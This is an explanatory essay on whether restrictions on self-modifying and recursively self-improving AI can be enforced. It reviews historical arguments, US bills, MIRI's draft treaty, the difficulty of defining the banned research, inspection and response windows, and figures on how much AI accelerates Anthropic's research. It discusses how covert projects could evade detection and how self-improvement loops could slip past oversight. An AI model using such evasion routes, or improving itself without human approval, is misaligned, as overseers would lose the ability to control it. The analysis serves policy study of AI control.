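# Can restrictions on self-modifying AI research be enforced as hardware improves?

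## The proposal to give up self-modifying AI and the case that it cannot be enforced

Self-modifying AI changes its own code, internal settings or training process, or builds its own successor. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want the world to give up work on such systems, or at least strictly limit it, because they fear a machine that improves itself faster than people can check it. Giving up a line of research because its results look too dangerous is usually called relinquishment. Many opponents of relinquishment agree that the research is dangerous but argue that a ban would fail, because the research is easy to hide and each year's better hardware puts it within reach of more people.

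### How an AI system could improve itself

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they repeatedly feed the network examples, measure its errors, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce those errors. Inference is the use of the finished system, when the weights stay fixed and the system computes an answer to a user's input.

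Training a model and running it (inference) both take compute, the processing done by AI chips, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single additions and multiplications. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and inference takes two per weight for each token processed. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate one token. The compute used to train it once is enough to generate about 30 trillion tokens. So anyone with enough chips to train a capable system can also run a great many copies of it, and could use those copies for AI research.

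Algorithms are the recipes: the design of the network, the training procedure, the way a system uses its time while it answers. With a better algorithm, developers reach the same capability on less compute, and algorithmic efficiency measures how little they need. Hardware enters through price-performance, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. The two effects multiply. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *a* each year and price-performance by a factor *p*, then the cost of reaching a given capability after *t* years is

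cost(*t*) = cost(today) / (*a* × *p*)ᵗ

If *a* × *p* were 2, an illustrative value, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in ten years. Much of the pessimism about enforcement is based on this formula.

A system could modify itself in several ways. It could rewrite the software around its network, generate data and retrain its own weights on them, or design the training run for a successor. Self-modification is recursive self-improvement (RSI) only when each improved version is better at making the next improvement. A compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run) can compile itself and come out faster, but this is not RSI, because the faster version has no new methods for speeding up code and the gain ends there.

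Even then, a runaway process is not guaranteed. If the first round of improvement takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds can fit into two years, at least until the process hits a physical limit. If each round instead takes 10% longer than the one before because the easy improvements run out, ten rounds take about sixteen years.

Sources define the term differently. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in the RAND Corporation paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, apply it as soon as AI systems contribute to their own improvement. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* limits it to AI systems that autonomously build successive generations of more powerful AI, at ever faster speeds. The choice of definition affects whether current systems qualify. Several leading laboratories say publicly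 that AI writes most of their new code, but Sarma and colleagues note that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successor.

### From Good's machine to the current proposals

The British statistician I. J. Good described the idea of self-improving AI before the technology existed, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The conclusion also assumes that the machines' ability to find improvements grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them.

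Good thought that human survival depended on building the machine early, and he was not asking anyone to stop. He wrongly expected it, more probably than not, before the end of the twentieth century. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers kept his argument but worried about whether the machine would be that docile.

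Thirty-five years later Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite practical conclusion. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single atoms and molecules), because the products of all three might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a self-copying machine can become many. Joy expected that by 2030 manufacturers would build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, a doubling every eighteen months. He thought that would be enough for an intelligent robot, and that it was then only a small step to robots that make evolved copies of themselves. He considered and rejected two other ways out, leaving the Earth and building defensive shields. That left relinquishment, which he described as limiting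 "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge."

Joy knew how hard this would be. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but he thought the new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and that "knowledge alone" would be enough to use them. He also thought that commercial and military uses would be hard to separate. He drew hope from the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons and from the treaties against biological and chemical weapons that followed. He called verification, the gathering of evidence on whether a party keeps to a rule, "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one." He wanted inspection on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in physical facilities, new protection for trade secrets so that companies could bear the scrutiny, and a code of conduct under which scientists would blow the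 whistle on colleagues. His outline of an enforcement system was thin and more specific about the obstacles than about how to overcome them, and later skeptics could take several of their premises from him.

The best-known reply came from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose conversation with Joy in a hotel bar had first prompted Joy's worries. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real but disagreed about how much to give up. He argued that nanotechnology is the result of a long trend toward smaller devices, pursued by many groups for many purposes, so a government could not cancel it like a single project. He also argued that the benefits and risks come from the same work, and that a country or company that renounced technological progress would ruin itself economically. On enforcement, he argued that abandoning a broad field would drive it underground, where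 only the least responsible people, such as terrorists, would have the expertise.

This last argument has some force. Kurzweil also claimed that development underground would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", but a project that escapes regulators can still be short of money, equipment and colleagues. He did endorse a "fine-grained" kind of relinquishment. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, under which engineers would forgo devices able to replicate in the natural environment. He also liked a design in which any replicating device must fetch its instructions from a secure central server. A ban on self-modifying AI could be fine-grained if it left the rest of AI alone, but that depends on whether anyone can say where self-modification begins.

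Researchers at the 2017 Asilomar conference in California proposed controlling self-improving AI rather than giving it up. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed the resulting *Asilomar AI Principles* (Future of Life Institute, 2017). Under Principle 22, on recursive self-improvement, systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures." The principle does not specify the measures or who would impose them.

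Online, people concerned with AI risk went on arguing about an outright ban. Some thought a ban would work if governments enacted and enforced it, and that the obstacle was political. Others answered that hardware would keep improving until someone could build a "seed AI", a modest first program able to improve itself, in a basement. They pointed out that more computing power makes up for worse software, so each generation of chips lowers the skill a builder needs. Inspectors can look for a nuclear program's factories and supply lines, but these commenters thought AI research needed only a few computers. Even a monitor on every computer in the world would have to recognize dangerous code before anyone had written any. They thought governments could at most stop people from publishing, which would only delay the danger, and that less scrupulous developers would get ahead of those who obeyed.

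A minority instead concluded from the same facts that hardware should be restricted. Chip factories are few and expensive, and a large alliance of states might control them without a world government. Anthony Berglas had proposed in 2009 that computing power be restricted, but he later decided that this could not be done.

Proposals for binding limits have multiplied since 2025. That year the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that would cap the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. In September 2026 civil society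 groups at the UN General Assembly urged limits on recursive self-improvement (AI Safety Connect, *Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026). The same month the US congressman Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's *Civilizational extinction risk* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of the leading AI developer Anthropic, proposed a speed limit in November 2026, though he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

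### What enforcement would have to achieve

People who call a ban unenforceable often do not say what enforcement would have to achieve. Enforcement means verifying compliance and using penalties or force to deter or stop violations. States enforce their laws against murder and tax fraud, though both crimes happen every day. By that standard, a few secret AI projects would not make a ban unenforceable. But many skeptics have a much stricter standard in mind, because a self-improving machine, unlike a murder, might endanger everyone.

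The strictest standard for enforcement is that it stops every violation. Suppose that 20 groups could run a covert project (forbidden research done in secret), and that each has a 1 percent chance per year of succeeding. The chance that none of them succeeds in ten years is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If cheaper hardware raises the number of capable groups to 200, the chance drops to about two in a billion. These inputs are invented, but under any plausible inputs the ban would not meet this standard for long if the number of capable groups kept growing and their chance of success did not fall. By this standard the skeptic is clearly right that the ban cannot be enforced, but the same is true of nearly every law ever passed.

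A ban could instead allow for some violations, so long as others detect them in time to respond. Its success would then depend on the response window, the time between detecting a violation and the moment when a response comes too late. For example, if a covert project needs 24 months to produce a dangerous system and inspectors find it after 15, governments have nine months to respond. If they can agree on a response and carry it out in six, the ban holds. But if better chips and algorithms shorten the project to 12 months, inspectors who still need 15 will find it after the system is finished. Technical progress weakens this kind of ban too, but faster inspection and quicker decisions can recover some of the lost time.

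A ban might also succeed by deterring enough people to delay self-modifying AI for years. A would-be violator weighs the value of success against the chance of exposure and the penalty. Most companies and researchers have investors, careers and reputations to lose, so a moderate chance of exposure may deter them, but a government that expects a decisive military advantage may accept almost any risk. The length of the delay then depends on how far the remaining violators lag in resources. If costs halve every year, as in the earlier illustration, a group with a thousandth of the leading laboratories' present budget could afford their present capability in about ten years. If costs fell tenfold every year, the same group would need only three.

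A ten-year delay could achieve most of a ban's purpose for someone who wants time to learn how to make self-modifying AI safe, though it would be a failure for someone who wants to stop every violation. The forum commenters who dismissed a publishing ban because it would "only" delay the danger assumed that a ban has to stop every violation. Delay is part of the design of proposals that tie a prohibition to a future scientific consensus or aim to prevent a *premature* superintelligence.

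The right standard depends mostly on how much damage a single successful violation would do. If Good was right, and the first machine of its kind permanently leaves everyone else behind, only prevention or timely detection will do. If larger and better-equipped institutions could still contain whatever dangerous system a small hidden project produced, deterrence may be enough. The value of delay also depends on how people use the time, since after ten years without progress on safety, the world would face the same machine and it would be cheaper to build.

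### The skeptic's argument

No single author states the whole case against enforcement. Assembled from Joy's own doubts, Kurzweil's reply and the forum debates, it has five premises:

1. The research cannot be defined. Self-improvement shades into ordinary programming and ordinary AI research, so a rule narrow enough to tolerate will miss the dangerous work, and a rule broad enough to catch it will forbid a great deal else.
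2. The research cannot be detected. It consists of code and calculation on general-purpose machines, and an outsider cannot tell a forbidden computation from a permitted one.
3. Progress makes the research ever cheaper. Better chips and better algorithms keep lowering the resources that a violator needs, until small groups or individuals have enough.
4. The parties will cheat. The economic and military rewards are so large that states and companies will break the rule in secret, or refuse to join, and each will expect the others to do the same.
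5. Past regimes do not transfer. Inspectors of nuclear programs can look for rare materials and large plants, and AI research offers them nothing comparable.

Therefore, the skeptic concludes, nobody can enforce a restriction on self-modifying AI.

The premises are linked. Joy held that verification gets harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling relinquished activities from legitimate ones, so if the research has no clear definition, inspectors do not know what to look for. Cheating is more tempting when detection is unlikely, and cheaper research means more people could cheat.

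How much the skeptic must prove also depends on what the ban is meant to achieve. One determined and competent cheat is enough to show that a ban cannot stop every violation. To show that it cannot delay self-modifying AI by a decade, the skeptic must show that costs fall quickly, that the cheats are well funded, or that there are a great many of them. These are empirical claims about chips, algorithms, inspectors and governments, and they are tested one by one in the following sections.

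## Which research a restriction would forbid

The first premise of the skeptic's argument is that nobody can define the research a ban would forbid. Lawmakers could try to define it in at least four ways. A definition by process covers any AI system that alters itself. A definition by autonomy covers only alterations that no human has approved. A definition by result forbids any system from reaching a set level of capability, however its developers built it. A definition by input limits the compute used in any training run, whatever the resulting system can do.

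Most definitions in circulation mix these. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project of a US think tank, defines RSI as repeated self-modification that makes a system "meaningfully more capable". A prosecutor using that definition would have to prove that a system modified itself, that it did so repeatedly and that it became more capable as a result, and the definition sets no threshold for "meaningfully". An older definition depends on the designer's purpose. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reprints a 2007 passage in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described a seed AI as one "designed for" self-modification and RSI. That wording would exempt nearly everyone today, because developers train general-purpose models to write software, and the models' ability to work on AI comes from that same skill.

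### Six hard cases

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, is a coding program built around a language model. It rewrites its own code, runs each new version on a set of programming problems, and stores the working versions in an archive from which it derives later ones. Its score on one benchmark rose from 20 to 50 percent, while the weights of the language model stayed fixed. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced the same year, uses the company's Gemini models to generate changes to a piece of code, tests them and keeps the best. One of these changes sped up a routine used to train Gemini and shortened its training by about 1 percent.

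The other four cases are more ordinary. A model writes most of a laboratory's code, and engineers review it. A model generates text that the laboratory uses to train the model's successor. An agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps) keeps notes on what worked and writes small tools for its own later use. A tuning program, a type of software much older than language models, tries a few hundred settings for a training run and picks the best.

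Which of these a ban should cover is partly a matter of judgment. People who fear runaway AI don't generally worry about tuning programs or an assistant's notes. The Darwin Gödel Machine is small-scale recursive self-improvement (RSI), at least if its better versions are also better at finding improvements. AlphaEvolve, the code-writing model and the data-generating model all speed up AI research while people still direct it. A ban aimed only at the fully automatic loop would leave those three alone, so the table includes them on the stricter assumption that a ban should also stop the acceleration.

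| Definition | What it catches wrongly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Process: the system alters itself | Automated tuning and agents' notes; read literally, all training, since a network in training is a program that changes its own weights | AlphaEvolve, the code-writing model and the data-generating model, if "itself" means only the system's own code and weights |
| Autonomy: no human approves the change | Automated tuning and agents' notes, which nobody approves step by step | AlphaEvolve, the code-writing model and the data-generating model, as long as an employee signs off |
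| Result: the system reaches a set capability | Highly capable models that nobody uses for AI research | The Darwin Gödel Machine, and any other self-improving system until it reaches the set level |
| Input: training exceeds a set amount of compute | Large models built for any purpose | The Darwin Gödel Machine, which trains nothing, and the generation of training data, which is inference |

A definition by process is hard to write mainly because of the word "itself." AlphaEvolve improved the training of the models it runs on without rewriting AlphaEvolve, and a company could escape a narrow rule by having two models improve each other. A rule covering any work by AI on any AI system would close that gap, but it would also cover the engineers' coding assistant. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that much of AI research consists of optimizing software, testing experiments and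 building interfaces, and that a great deal of this is software engineering. Keeping AI out of AI research would therefore come close to keeping AI coding tools out of AI companies. Such a rule would be clear enough, but companies would lose tools they use for ordinary engineering. Observers disagree about whether those tools already amount to self-improvement. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research center at Georgetown University, notes that some see the early stages of Good's feedback loop in them and others see something more mundane.

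A definition based on autonomy is closer to what most people fear and would disturb current practice less, but human approval can mean very little. If a system proposes 1,000 changes a day and one employee reviews them in an eight-hour shift, each change gets about 29 seconds. A stricter rule could require that a person chose the research question or understood the change, but an inspector would find that much harder to check than a signature. Autonomy also comes in degrees, so the taxonomy from Sarma and colleagues, which sorts activity relevant to RSI into categories, suits the facts better than a yes-or-no test. They also point out that a regulator would lack the information needed to use such a taxonomy, because the leading laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research AI performs, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of each model's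 improvement comes from an AI's idea.

If a restriction defines forbidden research by the capabilities of the resulting system, evidence of a violation comes late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, warns that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, and that a halt must come before such a system is trained. A test after training may also understate what the system can do. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score without any change to its underlying model, so a model that tests below the legal limit could exceed it a month later with better tools.

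Compute is the easiest of the four to apply, because a developer can calculate it before the run begins. Ten thousand H100 chips (a common Nvidia AI chip), each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. But the total depends on which computation the rule counts. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights writes a trillion tokens of text, and the laboratory then trains a successor with 10 billion weights on them. By the rule of thumb for language models, writing the text takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP and the training about 6 × 10²². A rule that counts training alone would include less than a quarter of this compute.

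Drafters can combine the tests in two ways. A rule that forbids only research meeting both tests, such as unapproved changes to a model above a compute limit, spares more harmless work, but it misses any harmful research that either test would miss. A rule that forbids research meeting either test misses less harmful research, but it forbids all the harmless work that each test would forbid alone.

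### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most detailed proposal in the United States comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. They introduced the bill, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate, on September 23, 2026. MeriTalk, a trade publication, says Sanders introduced it on September 3, but that was only the announcement. A release that day, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out.

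The central definition narrowed in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's early summary, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the September 23 release, available in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the system had to exceed human performance across most domains. A system that only equals a competent person at many tasks would meet the first definition but not the second. Both versions define superintelligence by what a system can do, and both also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

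The bill also uses an input test. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department.

The bill covers self-improvement through a list of what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article hostile to the bill, reports that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears in the text once, without a definition. A precursor characteristic is any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The first is a system's capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate"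 AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others are its capacity to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and the ban extends to deployment inside a company.

This wording is broad when applied to the hard cases. The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own functions, and an assistant that writes itself a new tool arguably does too. A model that writes most of a laboratory's code probably has the capacity to accelerate AI research greatly, and because the test is capacity, the model would be illegal even if its owner used it only to write accounting software. AlphaEvolve's 1 percent saving is too small to count as a great acceleration, but a court might consider what else the system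 could do.

Casar describes a narrower restriction. In the September release he said that the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". He also told reporters that it targets RSI, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Both descriptions are limited to AI that works autonomously, while the phrase "greatly accelerate" covers much more. In Stan's account, which is milder still, a system's ability to change its own functions is a warning sign. That would call for monitoring, whereas on the reading in Reason and Roll Call the same ability makes the system unlawful.

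Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' current systems. The best evidence for this is the sponsors' own release, which says today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", nearly the same wording as the first forbidden trait. A defender could answer that automating "the process" of research means automating all of it. On that reading the trait covers no known system, since Sarma and colleagues found none that sets its own research agenda. The wording could therefore ban every frontier model or none, a serious defect given the penalties. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison for reckless or intentional violations, and a company faces what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

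The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse if it does not pass before that Congress ends in January 2027. Since the November elections, Casar has posted "Ban RSI" online and told a podcast that he wanted a "skinny bill" against RSI in the new Congress. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed back to the September bill, according to Reason. That bill does not define RSI, so the skinny bill would need its own definition.

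### Khanna's treaty and the Beijing red line

Ro Khanna, a California congressman, supports the Sanders and Casar bill but also wants a treaty with China. In a television interview that the news agency IANS reported in September 2026, he called for the United States and China to ban "recursive self-improving AI", with verification and some monitoring of the leading laboratories. He defined it as AI that humans no longer train and that "can train itself", and said nobody could build it yet.

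Two sponsors of a bill and one of its supporters disagree in public about whether what they want to ban already exists. Khanna's version would be easier for companies to accept because it probably covers none of the six hard cases. People still start and direct every training run in those cases, and the Darwin Gödel Machine does no training at all. For the same reason, his version would start to restrict research very late. A laboratory could automate nearly all of its research and remain legal as long as its staff launched the final run, and it might then be only a small step from a violation.

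Chinese and Western AI researchers had already proposed a line of this kind in March 2024, when they met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a statement of "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One of these is that no system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance. Including new systems closes the gap that AlphaEvolve exposes in a narrow process rule. Requiring assistance as well as approval means that a person has to take part in the work, which makes rubber-stamp approval less useful.

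The Beijing statement doesn't specify what a person must approve. Zhang and her colleagues approved the Darwin Gödel Machine's run when they started it, but nobody approved the individual rewrites. If approving the run is enough, the red line allows a loop to run unattended for months, but if each change needs approval, it forbids automated tuning. The statement could leave this open because it wasn't binding. A treaty would have to choose something in between, such as requiring new approval whenever a system's test scores have risen by a fixed amount.

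### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty restricts research according to what it leads to, whether a person or a machine does it, so the treaty doesn't have to settle what counts as self-modification. It restricts work that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and it distinguishes banned, controlled and expressly permitted research. A human team that finds a much cheaper way to train general models would violate it just as an AI system would. A new method for training large models on scattered home computers would presumably be restricted for making the agreement harder to verify, because inspectors could no longer find the training.

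The draft treaty also limits training compute. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The prohibition starts at a tenth of the compute that would trigger Sanders and Casar's proposed pause. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to estimates MIRI cites. A developer who repeated either run would break the treaty but would not trigger the American pause. Better algorithms would make the treaty's limits less effective, so the draft restricts research as well.

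The draft's most useful idea for defining restricted research is a whitelist. Inspectors check that training runs in the monitored range use only approved methods, and they treat any novel method as evidence of restricted research. The monitor needs to recognize only code that the authorities have already approved, which answers online skeptics' objection that a monitor would need to recognize dangerous code before anyone had written it. The whitelist would also delay harmless new methods, since even hospital researchers with a safe one would have to wait for permission once their training run passed 10²² FLOP. The draft reduces this problem with exceptions for safe, application-specific AI such as self-driving cars.

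A more serious difficulty is that a restriction may have to cover inference. MIRI concedes that once AI can substantially automate its own development, controls have to cover running models as well as training them, which would be more invasive. Its 2025 framework concentrates on training because MIRI hoped AI development would stop before that point. A year later, Sarma and colleagues describe AI as already automating significant parts of AI research, so an agreement signed now might have to start with the more invasive controls. Controls on training alone would not catch the Darwin Gödel Machine, because every step of its self-improvement is inference and none of it would appear in a record of training runs.

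### Narrow AI, general AI and vague borders

Any exception for application-specific AI needs a border between narrow systems, built for one kind of task, and general ones. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt argued in 2012 that no such border was clear enough for government policy. They asked at what level of intelligence a state would ban an automated call-center chatbot or a house-cleaning robot. They could point to two workshops where specialists had failed to settle such questions. One, where about a dozen experts worked largely on tests for human-level general AI, reached no definitive conclusion, and an earlier one with US Navy research funding produced even less. Their own example of the overlap was OpenCog, a general AI project whose learning modules also worked as narrow AI. Goertzel led that project and had an interest in its staying legal, but that interest does not explain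 the workshops' failure.

Goertzel and Pitt's objection is somewhat weaker now than in 2012, when nobody knew what early general AI would look like. It turned out to be large models that are very expensive to train, so the amount of training compute is now a rough but largely undisputed way to tell most general systems from most house-cleaning robots. This test works only for whoever trains the model. A small group can build a self-improving program around an existing general model without a large training run, and its work looks like any other software project. The objection is much stronger for such a group than for a company with a data center.

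Legislators also regulate without sharp boundaries more often than the objection implies. American law forbids mergers that may "substantially" lessen competition, and no formula determines which ones do. The competition authorities publish guidelines with numerical thresholds, revise them periodically, and examine large mergers before they happen. Drug law faces an even more similar problem, since a chemist can alter a banned molecule faster than a legislature can ban the new one. Since 1986 US law has therefore also covered substances "substantially similar" to the banned ones. Even the workshop that Goertzel and Pitt cited recommended that experts run several rigorous tests in different settings and form an overall judgment. A licensing office could reasonably use that procedure, though it would make a poor criminal statute.

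The difference matters in the United States, where courts strike down criminal laws too vague for an ordinary person to know what they forbid. A 20-year sentence for recklessly possessing a system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence is open to that challenge. Vagueness is a smaller problem for the charter system in the same bill, because a company that is unsure can ask the department before it trains anything, rather than getting its first answer from a jury.

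Regulators would still have to decide which research to forbid, and experts have not agreed on where to draw the line. The Institute for Security and Technology finds broad agreement that recursive self-improvement is a security risk, but no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. The problem is harder between states, because no common authority can settle a disputed case unless the parties create one. MIRI's proposal would give that role to an executive council that begins with only the United States and China. Changes would need the consent of only a few parties so that the rules can keep up with the technology, but this means two governments could rewrite the definitions that apply to every other country.

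## What developers would give up

The more research a restriction forbids, the more developers give up, and the more a laboratory gains by secretly ignoring it. Kurzweil warned that renouncing technological progress would mean economic ruin, but he could not put a number on the loss. A rough estimate is possible now because AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI. Nearly all of these figures are self-reported, and most come from Anthropic.

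### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the lines added to the company's production code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This is probably an undercount, because the company's records miss some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code generated by other software. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

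Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, has examined how large the overstatement might be. If half of a researcher's time goes on work other than coding, such as reading results, and AI cannot speed up or replace that work, then even instant code would only double the researcher's output. Some of the extra code also goes into jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

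Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26 percent of the work had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that none had reached AL5. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

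Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company admits that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes.

OpenAI has published less information of this kind. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, it said that its staff had used early versions of the model to debug the model's training run, according to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. That shows AI helping to build its successor, but not how much time this saved.

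The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave the outside researchers about eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On the company's index of test scores, the rate of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI.

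The doubling could be an overestimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Readers also have to trust METR's judgment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

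Staff estimates are far higher and deserve less weight. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that AI multiplied their output by about four. By October, users of the best internal model claimed a factor of twelve in informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey in a review of an earlier risk report, citing the survey's small sample, its question framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

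### The price of giving it up

Suppose that AI multiplies a laboratory's effective research labor by *m*, and that the pace of progress varies with labor raised to the power *b*. If the laboratory gives up AI in its research, its pace falls by

loss = 1 − 1 / *m*ᵇ

If AI triples effective labor and progress varies with its square root (*b* = ½), the laboratory has been moving √3, or about 1.73, times as fast as it would without AI. Giving AI up cuts its pace by about 42 percent. The square root is an assumption. It reflects the fact that extra researchers duplicate one another's work and take up the easier problems first, so tripling the staff does not triple the discoveries. The result depends heavily on both inputs:

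| AI multiplies research labor by | Loss if progress varies with the fourth root of labor | Loss if it varies with the square root | Loss if it is proportional to labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 3 | 24% | 42% | 67% |
| 10 | 44% | 68% | 90% |

Developers would lose less if compute were scarce, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If AI lets the staff prepare three times as many experiments but the laboratory has chips for only 50 percent more, the useful gain in labor is a factor of 1.5, and the loss drops from 42 to 18 percent. AI agents also run on chips, so a laboratory that switched them off could use some of those chips for experiments. METR saw no evidence that compute or anything else would seriously slow Anthropic over the following twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

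METR's figures allow a rough check that doesn't depend on the square root. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so giving up AI would cut the present pace by 40 percent. With the same share, the loss would be about 18 percent if the pace had risen by a factor of 1.3 and about 53 percent if it had tripled. The true loss may be somewhat larger, since Anthropic was already using AI in the comparison period.

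Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR thought the public version of that report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Yet by the same arithmetic, METR's central estimates imply that Anthropic moves only about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI (2 divided by 1.2). Anthropic's claim could still have been true in October, although the upper end of METR's range would make it false.

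Slowing research by about 40 percent would be a large loss for a company with competitors, but not the ruin that Kurzweil predicted. Developers could keep and sell their current models. If every laboratory complied, none would fall behind the others, and work that now takes ten years would take about seventeen. A single violator, however, would progress 1.73 times as fast as the others and gain nearly nine months on them each year.

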